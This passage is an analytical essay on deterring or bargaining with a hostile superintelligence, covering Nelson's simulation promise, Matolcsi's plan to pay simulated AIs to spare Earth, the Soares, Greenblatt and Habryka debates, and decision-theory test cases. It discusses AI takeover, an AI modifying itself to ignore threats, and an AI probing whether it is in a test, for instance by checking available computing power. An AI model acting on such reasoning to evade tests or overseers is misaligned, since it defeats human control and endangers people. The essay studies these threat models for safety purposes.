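The participant was replying to someone who would rather be tortured in a simulation than give in. That person cared about winning in base reality and thought their copies would agree. The participant interpreted this as discounting whatever happens in a simulation. If simulated gains and losses count a thousandth as much as real ones, complying is worth −4.995 and defying is worth 24.95, so the AI should defy the threat.

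More generally, let p be the AI's credence that it is a copy and w the weight it gives to simulated outcomes. Complying is better if

110 × w × p > 60 × (1 − p)

With no discount, w is 1 and the AI should comply if p is above about 35%. If w is 0.001, p must be above about 99.8%. A heavy discount therefore has the same effect as a low credence, and a high enough credence can offset any discount unless w is zero.

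The AI in Nelson's example has no reason to discount at all, because if it calculates C inside a simulation, real hardware has still calculated C. So when the simulators switch off the copy, they prevent what the real AI wants.

A paperclipper that cares only about paperclips in base reality is different. It will reason that if it is in a simulation, nothing it does affects the number of real paperclips, so it may as well act as if it is real. Its w is zero, so it should defy the threat even if it is 99.9999% sure that it is a copy. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) credits this objection to Donald Hobson and replies that developers may first test an AI in a simulation, and will never release it if it kills people there. This gives even a paperclipper a reason to behave well in such tests. But it doesn't help Nelson's original plan, because his simulators already have a friendly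 AI and don't intend to release a rogue one.

The plan can also fail against an AI that values simulated paperclips and always wants more. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that an AI with insatiable goals might ignore even a high credence that it is in a simulation, because it has much more to gain if it is real. Suppose the real AI would give up a billion times as many paperclips by sparing the Earth as the simulators would let a copy make. It should then spare the Earth only if it thinks it is at least a billion times more likely to be a copy than to be real.

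An AI that wants only to finish one calculation has a satiable goal, one that limited resources can fully satisfy. It may be able to finish without the Earth, so it would gain little by taking the Earth and could lose everything if it is a simulated copy. This makes the plan most promising against AIs of this kind. But there are many possible AIs like this, since one might want digits of pi, digits of Euler's constant or very large primes, and nobody could promise to simulate them all. Participants in the 2010 discussion disagreed about whether simulating a random sample would be enough to deter any particular AI.

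### Refusing to understand the threat

Another objection is that before the AI first looks at the outside world, it could modify itself so that it can't understand such threats. Anyone who later simulated it accurately would find that it had already done this. Within the simulation, the AI would therefore have moved before Nelson, even though he made his promise decades in advance in order to move first.

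A participant in the 2010 discussion worked out when this would benefit an AI that wants to finish a calculation. The answer depends on three probabilities, all by the AI's own estimate:

- Pg is the probability that it finishes the calculation if it spares the Earth.
- Pb is the probability that a real AI finishes if it takes the Earth. This is higher than Pg because nobody will be left to switch it off.
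- Pn is the probability that it is not in a simulation.

If the AI modifies itself, it will take the Earth. It then finishes with probability Pb if it is real, and never finishes if it is a copy, because the simulators cut it short. Its overall chance of finishing is Pb × Pn. If it doesn't modify itself, it spares the Earth and finishes with probability Pg whether it is real or a copy. Modifying itself therefore pays only if

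Pb × Pn > Pg

If Pb is 0.999, the results are as follows:

| Pg | Modifying pays if Pn is above | Credence in being a copy that is enough to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.991 | About 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | About 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.501 | About 50% |

An AI that is almost certain to succeed without the Earth should leave its understanding intact if it thinks there is even a 1% chance that it is a copy. An AI that expects people to switch it off half the time is much harder to deter. The participant concluded that nobody should build an AI that refuses to believe it could be in a simulation, because its Pn would be close to 1 no matter what anyone promised.

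The calculation assumes that the simulators cut short even copies that have made themselves unable to understand the threat. If the simulators let such copies finish because threatening them is pointless, an AI always gains by modifying itself this way. The simulators therefore have to be willing to carry out the threat even when it can't influence the copy they are running. An AI that foresaw this might decide not to modify itself.

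A defender of the plan replied that it is bound to fail only if every AI makes itself ignore all threats, even those from agents it considers irrational, and every such simulation counts as a threat. An AI might find it hard to ignore threats without also ignoring other things. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI could publicly change its goals so that it would lose by giving in to blackmail. But blackmail is difficult to define, and the AI might still want to be able to bribe some enemies into becoming allies.

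### Soares on threats that might work

An AI that follows LDT may not need to modify itself, because it may already refuse threats as a policy, for the same reasons that apply to the basilisk. Soares argued in 2022 that this defeats plans like Nelson's. To give the threat its best chance of working, he imagined an AI that cares only about its own sensory rewards and so can't dismiss what happens to it in a simulation. In his scenario, humans survive in a few futures, where they make enormous numbers of copies of this AI and give a low reward to those that betray them.

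According to Soares, such a threat could change an LDT agent's behaviour only if the humans would carry it out even when they knew that it had no effect. They would have to establish that the AI definitely does not give in to threats, and then spend resources on punishing its copies anyway. But they made the threat because they thought it might work. Once they know that it doesn't, they no longer have that reason to carry it out, and an AI that understands them can expect that they won't.

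Someone might be stubborn enough to punish the copies even if the AI ignores the threat. Soares suspects that the AI should ignore this person too, because giving in would encourage other agents to make themselves equally stubborn and exploit it. He grants that an LDT agent could give in if it expected to meet no agents that would exploit it this way. His argument is therefore convincing against people who make the threat only because it might work, but against stubborn people it depends on a guess about who else is in the universe.

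*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a forum post from May 2025, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky takes a similar view. He argues that a rational agent should normally do at least as well as a rock, since it could always behave like one. A possible reply is that someone might attack even a rock, to show other victims that turning into one won't protect them. Nelson's simulators would have a similar reason not to spare AIs that ignore their promise, because the promise is addressed to many possible AIs and sparing some would encourage the rest to ignore it too.

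### From a threat to a bargain

Nelson's original plan may not be a threat. Soares has in mind humans who give something up to make things worse for the AI. But without Nelson's promise, the copy would not exist and nobody would calculate C for it. A copy that tries to destroy humanity and loses its power supply is therefore no further from its goal than it would be without the promise, while a copy that relents gets C.

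Others on the mailing list recast the plan as cooperation, in which friendly and rogue AIs all simulate one another and neither side needs to move first. A rogue AI that wins in one possible future spares the people there, and in return, the friendly AI that wins in another future runs the rogue AI's calculation. A participant in the 2010 discussion pointed out that the rogue AI then doesn't have to wonder whether it is a copy. It only has to believe that the other side will keep the bargain and care about what happens in another future.

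This is acausal trade, and an LDT agent that ignores threats could still accept it if the terms were good enough. Bostrom has explored a related idea for cases where people can't solve the control problem in time. In a notice about his draft paper on this "Hail Mary" approach, the Future of Humanity Institute says that a creative use of acausal trade could make an acceptable outcome more likely. According to Turchin, Bostrom would give our AI a goal that makes it want to follow the lead of other AIs that may exist elsewhere in the multiverse.

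### Nelson's list of failures

Nelson never claimed that his plan was reliable. Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, calls it a possible last line of defence and lists six ways in which an AI could be immune to it:

1. It destroys the world before it considers whether it is in a simulation.
2. Its reasoning is flawed in a way that makes it reject the possibility.
3. Its creators, who believe their own world is real, program it to assume that its world is real too.
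4. It evolved, and acting as if it is not in a simulation was useful enough to become a fixed assumption.
5. It follows something like EDT and makes many simulated copies of itself.
6. Its goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or forbid it to let anyone manipulate it.

The fifth case is Dr. Evil's defence in the brain race. In the first four cases, Nelson thinks the AI would be irrational in one sense, because AIs in its position would do better on average if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. In the comments, Michael Vassar added that the AI might think it was more likely to be in some other kind of simulation, where sparing people was not the best policy. Nelson also passed on a suggestion from the writer Gwern that an AI could use more and more computing power to see whether its world ran out of it.

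*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson's updated list, puts more emphasis on human failures. People may have no real chance of building a friendly AI. If they do build one, they may not bother to run the simulations, or they may decide that the simulations take too many resources, worry that a copy will escape, or think it wrong to create such minds. They may also keep the promise in some trivial way that deters nobody. To make the promise easy to keep, Nelson had proposed an "Open Promise" in November 2007. Under it, a friendly AI would choose the most effective promise that people could have made, and carrying it out would take no more than about a hundred-thousandth of people's resources.

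Even so, the people who keep the promise gain nothing by keeping it, because they live in the future where the friendly AI won. They are like someone who has lost the coin toss in counterfactual mugging. CDT and EDT both advise them to save their resources, unless they value keeping their word. An updateless friendly AI might run the simulations without any promise, and Nelson recognized that nobody would then need to make one now.

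He also doubted that everyone who accepted the argument would act on it. He guessed that Elga himself would not surrender in Dr. Evil's place, but admitted that nobody could test this. The 2012 list adds that simulation arguments never change what humans do, and that the reasons for this may apply to other intelligent beings.

Turchin tries to fix some of these weaknesses by appealing to any friendly AI, anywhere, to simulate so many rogue AIs that the simulated ones outnumber the real ones. The plan therefore no longer depends on people on Earth building a friendly AI. A rogue AI could respond with copies of its own, but Turchin expects the friendly AI to make more, because it might control a galaxy while the rogue AI would still be young and weak.

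Turchin also estimates the AI's incentive to spare people. The AI should give a probability of at least 0.5 to being in a simulation, 0.1 to the simulation being a test of its behaviour, and 0.1 to the test being about whether it harms its creators. The product is a 0.5% chance that killing people will get it switched off. Sparing them would use less than a millionth of its resources, so the expected benefit is at least 5,000 times what it gives up.

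The three probabilities are guesses, but the AI would still have a reason to spare people even if their product were thousands of times too high. More seriously, the calculation gives a simulated loss the same weight as a real one, which a paperclipper might not do. It also leaves out simulators who want something else. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says there is no particular reason for simulators to favour AIs that treat us well, and mentions an alien who would be upset if the AI did not kill us. Nelson's promise has an advantage over the basilisk here because someone really has promised to reward mercy, though an appeal to unknown simulators has less of this advantage.

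The idea still has supporters. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes teaching AIs a "Simulation Theology", in which harming humans might lead someone to end the simulation. Mental Maths Mentor (2026), in *A Neglected Alignment Strategy*, argues that uncertainty about being in a simulation makes sufficiently intelligent AIs more inclined to cooperate, and that the effect grows with intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect a more intelligent AI to be better at recognizing that it is real. Greater intelligence would help a rogue AI look for flaws in a simulation, but it would also help a friendly AI remove them. The friendly AI in Nelson's plan can take as long as it likes to do this.

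## Paying a simulated AI to spare humanity

Nelson's promise has no hold on a paperclipper that cares only about paperclips in base reality. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes to get round this by paying simulated AIs in real planets. He supposes that people succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their values, and go on to settle much of the universe. They then spend a small part of their wealth as follows:

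1. They simulate many societies that are about to build a powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI, one that can just manage to take over the world and has had no time to build much cleverer successors. If computer simulations aren't good enough, people can let life evolve on real planets under a fake sky.
2. They wait for a hostile AI to take over in a simulation. It passes the test if it prevents anyone from building a rival AI, otherwise leaves the inhabitants alone, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on their planet for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it makes itself much more intelligent or starts testing whether its world is real.
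3. If it passes, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own universe, which it may use almost as it likes.
4. If it fails, they stop it, and the most it can hope for is a computer to run on.

A real AI that has just taken over the Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Once it has rewritten its code to spare humanity, it is free to conquer everything else. As it spreads, it will grow more confident that it is real, since few simulators would simulate so large a world, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

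### When a paperclipper should accept

Matolcsi's figures give the AI these payoffs, in planets:

| | The AI is real | The AI is in one of these simulations |
|---|---|---|
| It spares the Earth | −1 | +10 |
| It takes the Earth | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the AI's credence that it is in such a simulation, and suppose its utility is linear in paperclips, so ten planets' worth is ten times as good as one. Sparing the Earth is then worth 10p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. More generally, if the Earth is worth c to the AI and the reward is worth R, the AI should comply when p is above c/(c + R). A reward of a thousand planets would lower the threshold to about 0.1%.

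The simulators can also raise p by running more simulations. Suppose half of all species that build a superintelligence succeed in aligning it, and each successful species simulates two takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a young AI should be two-thirds confident that it is in a simulation. If only one species in a hundred succeeds, p is about 2% with two simulations per successful species and 9.2% with ten, which is just enough. This way of counting assumes that the successful and unsuccessful worlds both exist, for instance as branches of a quantum multiverse. If only one of them does, the effect of extra simulations depends on whether one accepts the self-sampling or the self-indication assumption, as it did for Nelson's copies.

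### Soares's case against such bargains

Matolcsi was answering a 2022 dialogue in which Soares argues against the hope that an AI following LDT would leave humanity a share of the universe. He argues that such an AI cooperates only when doing so better serves its goals. It takes only the opaque box from Omega, but it takes both boxes from Omicron, who fills the opaque box regardless of the AI's choice. It also defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

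People who release an AI they don't understand are much like the rock. Suppose they inspect its code, guess that there is an even chance it will hand over half the universe, and release it because a quarter of the universe in expectation sounds good. They would have released a treacherous AI on the same grounds, so an AI gains nothing by keeping its word. It has a reason to keep the bargain only if they would have noticed that it was going to cheat. Soares thinks that anyone able to read an AI's mind that well could build a friendly one instead.

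*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the same argument with a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. Programs that can read each other's code are in the mechanics' position. Researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute designed one called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is quite different. People can't make such deals with a future superintelligence because they can't work out how it will decide.

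Matolcsi's scheme avoids this problem because the AI performs its side first. The simulators use their own superintelligence to check whether the AI has bound itself, and they pay only if it has. Nobody on the real Earth needs to verify anything, but the AI must believe that somebody, somewhere, will pay.

Soares's dialogue also considers simulations. One plan is for humanity to ask the AI for half of everything it can reach from Earth, an amount Soares calls half a "universe-shard", and to use that half to simulate and reward copies of the AI. If the reward is 1% of a shard, the AI compares these totals:

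| The AI's choice | Universe-shards of paperclips |
|---|---|
| It takes everything | 1 |
| It gives humanity half | 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 |

The AI takes everything. Humanity can't make the offer attractive by simulating more copies, because it can never give back more than the AI gave up. Matolcsi agrees, but the simulators in his proposal live in worlds where no hostile AI took over. They have resources of their own, so they offer ten planets in return for one.

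Soares also argues that an AI could tell reality from a simulation by the computing power available. Factoring a large enough number takes a lot of computation, but the answer is easy to check, so an AI that gets the right factors knows that the computation was done. As with Nelson's plan, this is a problem mainly for simulators without a superintelligence of their own. Matolcsi's rules also require the AI to commit itself before it runs the test.

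Soares adds that simulators might as easily reward the AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews, as for being kind to humans. Matolcsi replies that an AI wondering who would simulate the Earth just before superintelligence arrives should think first of the descendants of people like us. He wrote his post partly so that a future AI would find evidence in it that some people want to carry out the plan.

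This is a better answer than a believer in Roko's basilisk could give to the objection about rival AIs. Let r be the AI's credence in simulators who would pay ten planets for destroying humanity. Complying is then worthwhile only if

10(p − r) > 1 − p − r

so p has to exceed r by a fair margin. For the basilisk, nobody could say which of the two probabilities was larger. Here there is a reason to expect p to be larger, because people who lived through the danger would care about this planet in particular, and it is hard to think of anyone with a comparable reason to want its inhabitants dead. Matolcsi adds that other bidders with no special interest in the Earth would find it hard to outbid people who would give a galaxy for it.

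Soares also objects that nobody knows how to define a good future precisely enough to ask for it in a contract. Matolcsi thinks the AI only has to predict what the simulators will reward, much as it learned in training to predict what people would approve of. To help it, he says he would pay ten planets for leaving humanity alone, minus a deduction for each person the AI kills. He would pay ten more for improvements to the Earth that he would later endorse and its inhabitants don't mind. If the AI preserves only a small free population, he would pay two.

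### How rare are the worlds that could pay?

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that the successful worlds may be too rare to supply the resources needed to save the others. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance of surviving because she thinks one outcome is nearly inevitable but doesn't know which. She need not think that humanity survives in 20% of the branches of a quantum multiverse.

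Suppose that humanity fails, and would have succeeded only if 75 independent quantum events, each with even odds, had all gone the right way. There is then one branch with survivors for about every 4 × 10²² without. Soares estimates that a star system is about one part in 10²⁴ of the resources reachable from Earth. If the survivors gave up everything they own, they could offer the AI in each failed branch about 26 star systems. With 80 such events, they could offer less than one, because each additional event halves the offer. Soares's figure of 75 is only approximate.

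A single planet is much cheaper than a star system. However, an AI that spares the Earth may lose time as well, since the quickest way to start expanding might be to turn the whole planet into a factory for space probes. If Anyone Builds It also stresses that the resources humans control would be especially useful to an AI at this stage. Using an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, Matolcsi calculates that a year's delay puts one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If aliens are expanding towards us, the loss could be as much as one part in 100 million. From these figures one can work out how many coincidences would leave the survivors just able to cover each loss with all they have:

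| What the AI gives up | Share of reachable resources | Even-odds coincidences |
|---|---|---|
| A planet with the mass of the Earth | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 98 |
| A star system | 10⁻²⁴ | 80 |
| A year, without aliens | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 32 |
| A year, with aliens | 10⁻⁸ | 27 |

The AI would lose far more from the delay than from giving up the planet. If sparing humanity delays the AI by a year, the bargain could fail even if humanity survived in many more branches than Soares suggested. Matolcsi accepts that it would be hard to compensate the AI for a year's delay if humanity survived in only one branch in a billion.

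Matolcsi's main reply is that Soares starts counting branches too late. The payers don't have to be the same people as the victims, so one can count all the branches that have split off over the past 200 years, including those where other people were born and handled the problem better. Those people need only be similar enough to us that his writing such a proposal here is evidence that somebody wrote one there. Soares answered that people in more distant branches would have many more failed populations to rescue, and less reason to choose ours. But there would also be more survivors, and what matters is the ratio of failures to successes. If one branch in ten succeeds, each success has nine failures to pay for, however many branches there are.

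Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, also argued against Soares using his own career as an example. Decades ago, one or two quantum events decided whether he or some other child was born. If his work reduces the risk of catastrophe by even one in ten billion, then a quantum event or two can shift humanity's chances by vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. If it doesn't, they said, he would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

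This shows that survival can't be that rare on average, but it doesn't show that the worlds that fail come close to succeeding. The whole benefit of Soares's work might come from worlds where the outcome could have gone either way, and he replied that those worlds are his reason for doing it. He also said that 2⁻⁷⁵ was the value of a star, not his estimate of anyone's chances. He thought 75 well-chosen quantum events would very likely have been enough to save a doomed world if they had come 50 years earlier. His best guess was that it would take more starting from the present, though he hadn't thought about it in detail.

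People did not know how hard alignment would be, and a young AI may not know either. Greenblatt proposes that civilisations insure one another before they find out. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of AI takeover, and each species would give up a thousandth of its future wealth to avoid extinction. If they agree that any species that keeps control of its planet will pay the AIs on the other planets to spare their inhabitants, everyone lives unless AIs take over all three, so each species' risk of extinction falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

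Soares compared this to a lifelong smoker with a tumour in his throat who wants to join an insurance pool. Competent civilisations, he argued, would look at their own prospects and decline to join. Greenblatt answered that this is counterfactual mugging again, with the difficulty of alignment in place of the coin, and that an updateless civilisation would pay even after learning that it was one of the lucky ones. Soares then objected that failures are correlated. If alignment is too hard for one species, it is probably too hard for others like it, and if the three planets always share the same fate, insurance leaves the risk at 1/2. Greenblatt expects that even if alignment is very hard, more than one in a thousand civilisations like ours would survive. If exactly one in a thousand did, each survivor would have to pay for 999 failures. Compensating those AIs for a loss of one part in 100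 million each would take about a hundred-thousandth of the survivor's wealth, so Greenblatt's version is affordable unless failures are almost perfectly correlated.

Soares withdrew another of his arguments about rarity. He had said that survivors couldn't know which civilisations had failed, and would waste their resources on AIs that never existed. He compared the problem to reconstructing the past of a gas that once filled a corner of a chamber and has since spread out. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of its molecules, but almost none of these arrangements would return to that corner if time ran backwards. On this argument, a real AI could be confident that it wasn't one of the survivors' inventions. Matolcsi replied that the AI would find it just as hard to distinguish real histories from merely plausible ones. He offered to bet $100 on the verdict of outside judges, and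 while they were settling the terms, Soares conceded that his argument was "straightforwardly incorrect". One reason he gave was that survivors could use a real case by finding another species in their own part of the universe that was about to release a hostile AI. Another participant still disagreed, arguing that an ideal reasoner would favour being real because that is the simpler explanation of what it sees.

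### Who would pay, and which AIs

The people who pay for all this have already survived and gain nothing by paying, like those who would have to keep Nelson's promise. Soares suspects they would rather spend their wealth to make one large universe as good as possible. Matolcsi thinks it is enough if a few people are willing to pay. If eight billion people divided the universe equally, eighty of them would together own the one part in 100 million that could make up for a year's delay in one failed world. He also says Soares and Yudkowsky are inconsistent if they tell parents that AI will probably kill their children but would not give up a billionth of humanity's future wealth to prevent it.

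Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, advised Matolcsi not to commit himself in advance, because acausal trade might expose him to dangers that nobody yet understands. Another commenter doubted that he could commit himself at all, comparing him to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up and then ignores the vow as an adult. Matolcsi answered that an adult may well honour a vow to spend one part in 100 million of his fortune on action figures. The commenter replied that rich people can afford such gestures because extra money is of little use to them, whereas a utilitarian could put every additional galaxy to good use. Matolcsi later promised only that, if he survives and no serious new objection appears, he will argue for the plan and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it. An AI could still accept, since a 50% chance that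 people will carry out the plan only halves what it can expect to receive.

The survivors also don't know which AIs to pay. One failed world may contain a paperclipper and another an AI that wants giant gold obelisks, and Soares pointed out that the survivors have a hard time guessing what killed everyone else. Matolcsi proposes that each surviving world pick a goal at random to reward. If there are a hundred equally common goals, a paperclipper wins in one failed world in a hundred, and one surviving world in a hundred pays in paperclips. The paperclipper's expected gain for each planet it gives up is therefore the same as if paperclips were the only possible goal.

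Random choice doesn't help if an AI wants something that the simulators refuse to provide. Matolcsi would try to compromise, for example by offering thirty planets of robot foxes to an AI that loves hunting foxes. Compromise may be impossible with some AIs, which would then have no reason to spare anyone.

The simulators' own ethics create another gap. Matolcsi insists that they should never create a being that won't eventually be glad to exist. An AI that finds its life a constant misery could then infer that it is real, and kill everyone. Matolcsi thinks this danger is unlikely to arise, and accepts it rather than abandon the rule. The simulators also can't refuse to create conscious AIs, since a conscious AI would then know it was not in a simulation.

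An AI that wants only to survive or to finish a limited task should be easier to deal with, as it was under Nelson's plan. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it built a successor aligned with humanity and handed over power. He would give it a 50% chance of survival if it only left humanity alone, and at most 25% if it harmed people needlessly. Greenblatt thinks this asks too much, because other civilisations could make offers to the same AI, and competition between them would let it demand more for its cooperation.

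### Simulation and acausal trade

Matolcsi regards his plan as a less confusing way to describe acausal trade. Soares, Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agree that the trade is the essential part and think the simulations add little. An AI with linear utility and a sensible decision theory doesn't care whether the survivors run a million simulations and pay ten planets for each, or predict its behaviour once and pay ten million planets. Soares adds that if an AI cares about its own experiences, weighted by how many copies have them, the plan becomes a threat, which the AI would ignore. Matolcsi denies that the plan is a threat, because even an AI that refuses to cooperate gets a computer to run on and is better off than if nobody had simulated it.

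The two versions do differ if the AI discovers that it is real. Under CDT, it then has no reason to spare anyone, because nothing it does on Earth can cause a distant civilisation to reward it. The simulation version therefore depends on deceiving the AI. An AI following FDT could still have a reason to spare humanity if the distant civilisation had modelled its decision procedure accurately, so the trade depends on prediction instead. Matolcsi keeps the simulations because the first AI to take over might not reason like an ideal trader, but might still be persuaded by a simple count of its copies. Greenblatt points out a weakness in relying on prediction alone. The AI would have to give up the most during the takeover and just after it, when it may still be bad at predicting what distant civilisations will do.

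After his concession, Soares still thought the plan amounted to selling people to aliens. A civilisation that finds a hostile AI can offer it a star for the people it spared or stored, with no need to hide and test the AI. An AI that expects such offers has a reason to keep people alive or stored. But buyers might want humans for many purposes, so Soares expected the result to be strange more often than pleasant. He conceded that buyers who honour an agreement to rescue one another are not a vanishingly small share of the total.

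### What happens to the prediction

Matolcsi's scenario refutes the claim that a misaligned superintelligence could have no reason to spare us, but it only qualifies the weaker prediction that such an AI would kill everyone. Soares and Habryka accept that surviving civilisations could in principle make sparing humanity worthwhile, and they disagree with Matolcsi mainly about how often this would happen.

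Matolcsi calls his argument a strong case against giving more than an 80% probability to the death of literally everyone. Someone otherwise certain of extinction would have to give the argument at least a 20% chance of working to come down to that figure. It works only if the AI takes such reasoning seriously, expects enough worlds to pay, gets no better offer, and can seize power without killing everyone first. If these four conditions are independent, their probabilities must average about two-thirds. That is possible, but nobody has the evidence to estimate any of them that precisely.

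The payment also does little to restrain the AI during the takeover. By mass, ten planets are about 3 × 10⁻²⁹ of the reachable universe. A paperclipper that thinks it is 50% likely to be in a simulation would therefore give up all ten to raise its chance of conquering a real universe by slightly more than that fraction. Matolcsi recognises this and expects an AI would still use nuclear weapons on the United States if that helped it win. He agrees with the researcher Paul Christiano that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions. A reply to Soares's earlier post *But why would the AI kill us?* also puts the chance of billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%.

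More recent estimates mostly leave simulations out. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt calls the possibility that we are in a simulation a huge complication and sets it aside. He adds that people should probably act much the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90%. Levin replied in 2026 that the likely outcomes are either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back. If he is right, the fighting could decide whether anyone survives before the AI has reason to consider distant payments.

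In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival, but say that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save him but leave him paralysed. The comparison suits Matolcsi's scenario, in which people keep one planet and lose control of everything else, an outcome he also regards as a tragedy.

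An AI might also spare people for more ordinary reasons. In Thompson's (2025) economic model, a selfish superintelligence holds back because people can flee to a rival AI, because it profits from what they produce, or because they can withhold future output. These reasons apply only while people have something to offer the AI, whereas Matolcsi's would apply even if the people on Earth were useless to it, since somebody else would reward the AI for sparing them.

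Habryka doubts that this should change what anyone does now. Only worlds that align their AI have anything to offer in exchange, so people can only make a rescue more likely by making alignment more likely, which they already had good reason to do.

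## When an extreme case refutes a decision theory, and when it misleads

Extreme cases can be used to argue against a decision theory, a rule for dividing belief, or a prediction about AI. In each case so far, defenders of the theory, rule, or prediction have a reply.

| Case | Target | Verdict | Why it seems absurd | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Evil | Elga's indifference principle | He surrenders in case he is the duplicate | Nobody can reach his battlestation | His memories can't tell him which man he is |
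| Adam and the deer | The self-sampling assumption | Adam expects a deer because of his plans | His plans don't affect the deer | Only his credence changes, not the chance |
| XOR blackmail | EDT | The homeowner pays $1,000 | Paying does nothing about termites | Among those who get the letter, payers have sound houses |
| Adversarial offer | CDT | The buyer pays $1 for a box worth 75 cents | He could decline for free | Some causal theories let him decline |
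| Bomb | FDT | The agent takes the box with the bomb | She knows it will kill her | People with this policy almost never find a bomb |
| Roko's basilisk | TDT and FDT | An AI tortures people who didn't help build it | Torture can't make it exist sooner | It gains nothing by threatening people who ignore threats |
| Simulated takeovers | The prediction that a hostile AI spares nobody | It spares the Earth | It gives way to simulators who may not exist | Worlds that could reward it may be too rare |

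Some of these cases are much stronger than others. To refute a decision theory with one of them, a critic has to show six things:

- The theory entails the verdict.
- The scenario is consistent and fully described.
- The theory is to blame, and not an assumption that the critic has added.
- The scenario doesn't reward or punish people for the theory they follow.
- The verdict still seems absurd when someone redescribes the scenario or changes its scale.
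- Rival theories don't fare as badly.

A critic who skips any of these gives the defender an easy reply. The comparison with rivals matters because people need some way to make decisions, and one bad verdict is a poor reason to replace a theory with one whose verdicts are just as bad.

### What the theory says about the scenario

XOR blackmail passes the entailment test because EDT does recommend paying, as evidential decision theorists who defend paying agree. Roko's basilisk fails the test because FDT recommends punishment only if enough people would give in to the threat, and nobody has shown that they would.

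A verdict can also depend on details that the story leaves out. MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't have to model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, she can beat chance using nationality alone. On the most natural reading of FDT, the link between choice and prediction is then a mere correlation, so the theory recommends taking both boxes, even though the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the motivation for FDT. Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this result.

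*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, develops a version of FDT in which a link between agent and predictor matters only if the agent can find it, check it and profit from it. Its recommendation changes with the predictor:

| How the predictor works | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| She goes by nationality | Take both boxes |
| She is a shrewd judge of people | Usually take both |
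| She simulates the agent | Take one |
| She simulates an agent who can tell simulation from reality | Take one in the simulation and both in reality |

The case has to be described in full, and saying that a reliable predictor has forecast the choice isn't enough. The adversarial offer qualifies because it specifies the seller's accuracy, the money in each box and the buyer's lack of a random device. MacAskill's original version of Bomb falls short because it leaves out what the simulation sees, though a critic can fix this in a sentence.

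A scenario can be very improbable and still be consistent. One reader of Schwarz's critique of FDT argued that extreme thought experiments are informative but impossible ones are not. If a blackmailer never errs and threatens only people who would pay, then a scenario in which he threatens an FDT follower, who would refuse to pay, is contradictory. Schwarz replied that his examples are possible because the predictors in them can err.

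A critic can find out what is to blame by changing one thing at a time. Isaacs and Levinstein did this by dimming one of their prisoner's two lights, so that nobody could blame EDT's advice on a theory of self-locating evidence. Adam's deer fails this test as an objection to a decision theory, because Adam's confidence comes from the self-sampling assumption.

### Fair problems and the argument from riches

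A well-known argument against CDT takes its usual name from Lewis's 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?" On this argument, a decision theory is supposed to help people get what they want. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, so the theory that recommends two-boxing must be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument for FDT and call it the main reason they believe in the theory. They say it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide books about the correct theory of rationality from their children in case believing them made the children worse off.

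Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some scenarios do this. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else, but this would be no reason to follow the theory, because we already know it gives bad advice almost everywhere else. Whether FDT gives bad advice is still in dispute, so a critic can't just assume that one-boxers are irrational people who got lucky.

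They therefore propose to compare theories only on fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. XOR blackmail is fair because the predictor cares only whether the homeowner will pay. The alphabet case is unfair, and so is a case in which a mind reader gives someone $1,000,000 for being the sort of person who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

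Bentham's Bulldog uses almost the same example to make the opposite point. A predictor fills a box with a million dollars if and only if the agent would two-box in Newcomb's problem, so two-boxers get rich. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if this seems unfair, Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because it also ties the money to a judgement about a decision problem. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor is forecasting the choice the agent is now making, whereas here she gets money for what she would do in a problem she isn't facing, and has no relevant choice to make.

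Whether that difference makes Newcomb's problem fair depends on what it means for an outcome to "depend on" a choice, and Schwarz points out that each school can understand this in its own way. Causal decision theorists will say the problem isn't fair, because the payout also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often do better than FDT. FDT does best only if "depends" means roughly what FDT takes it to mean.

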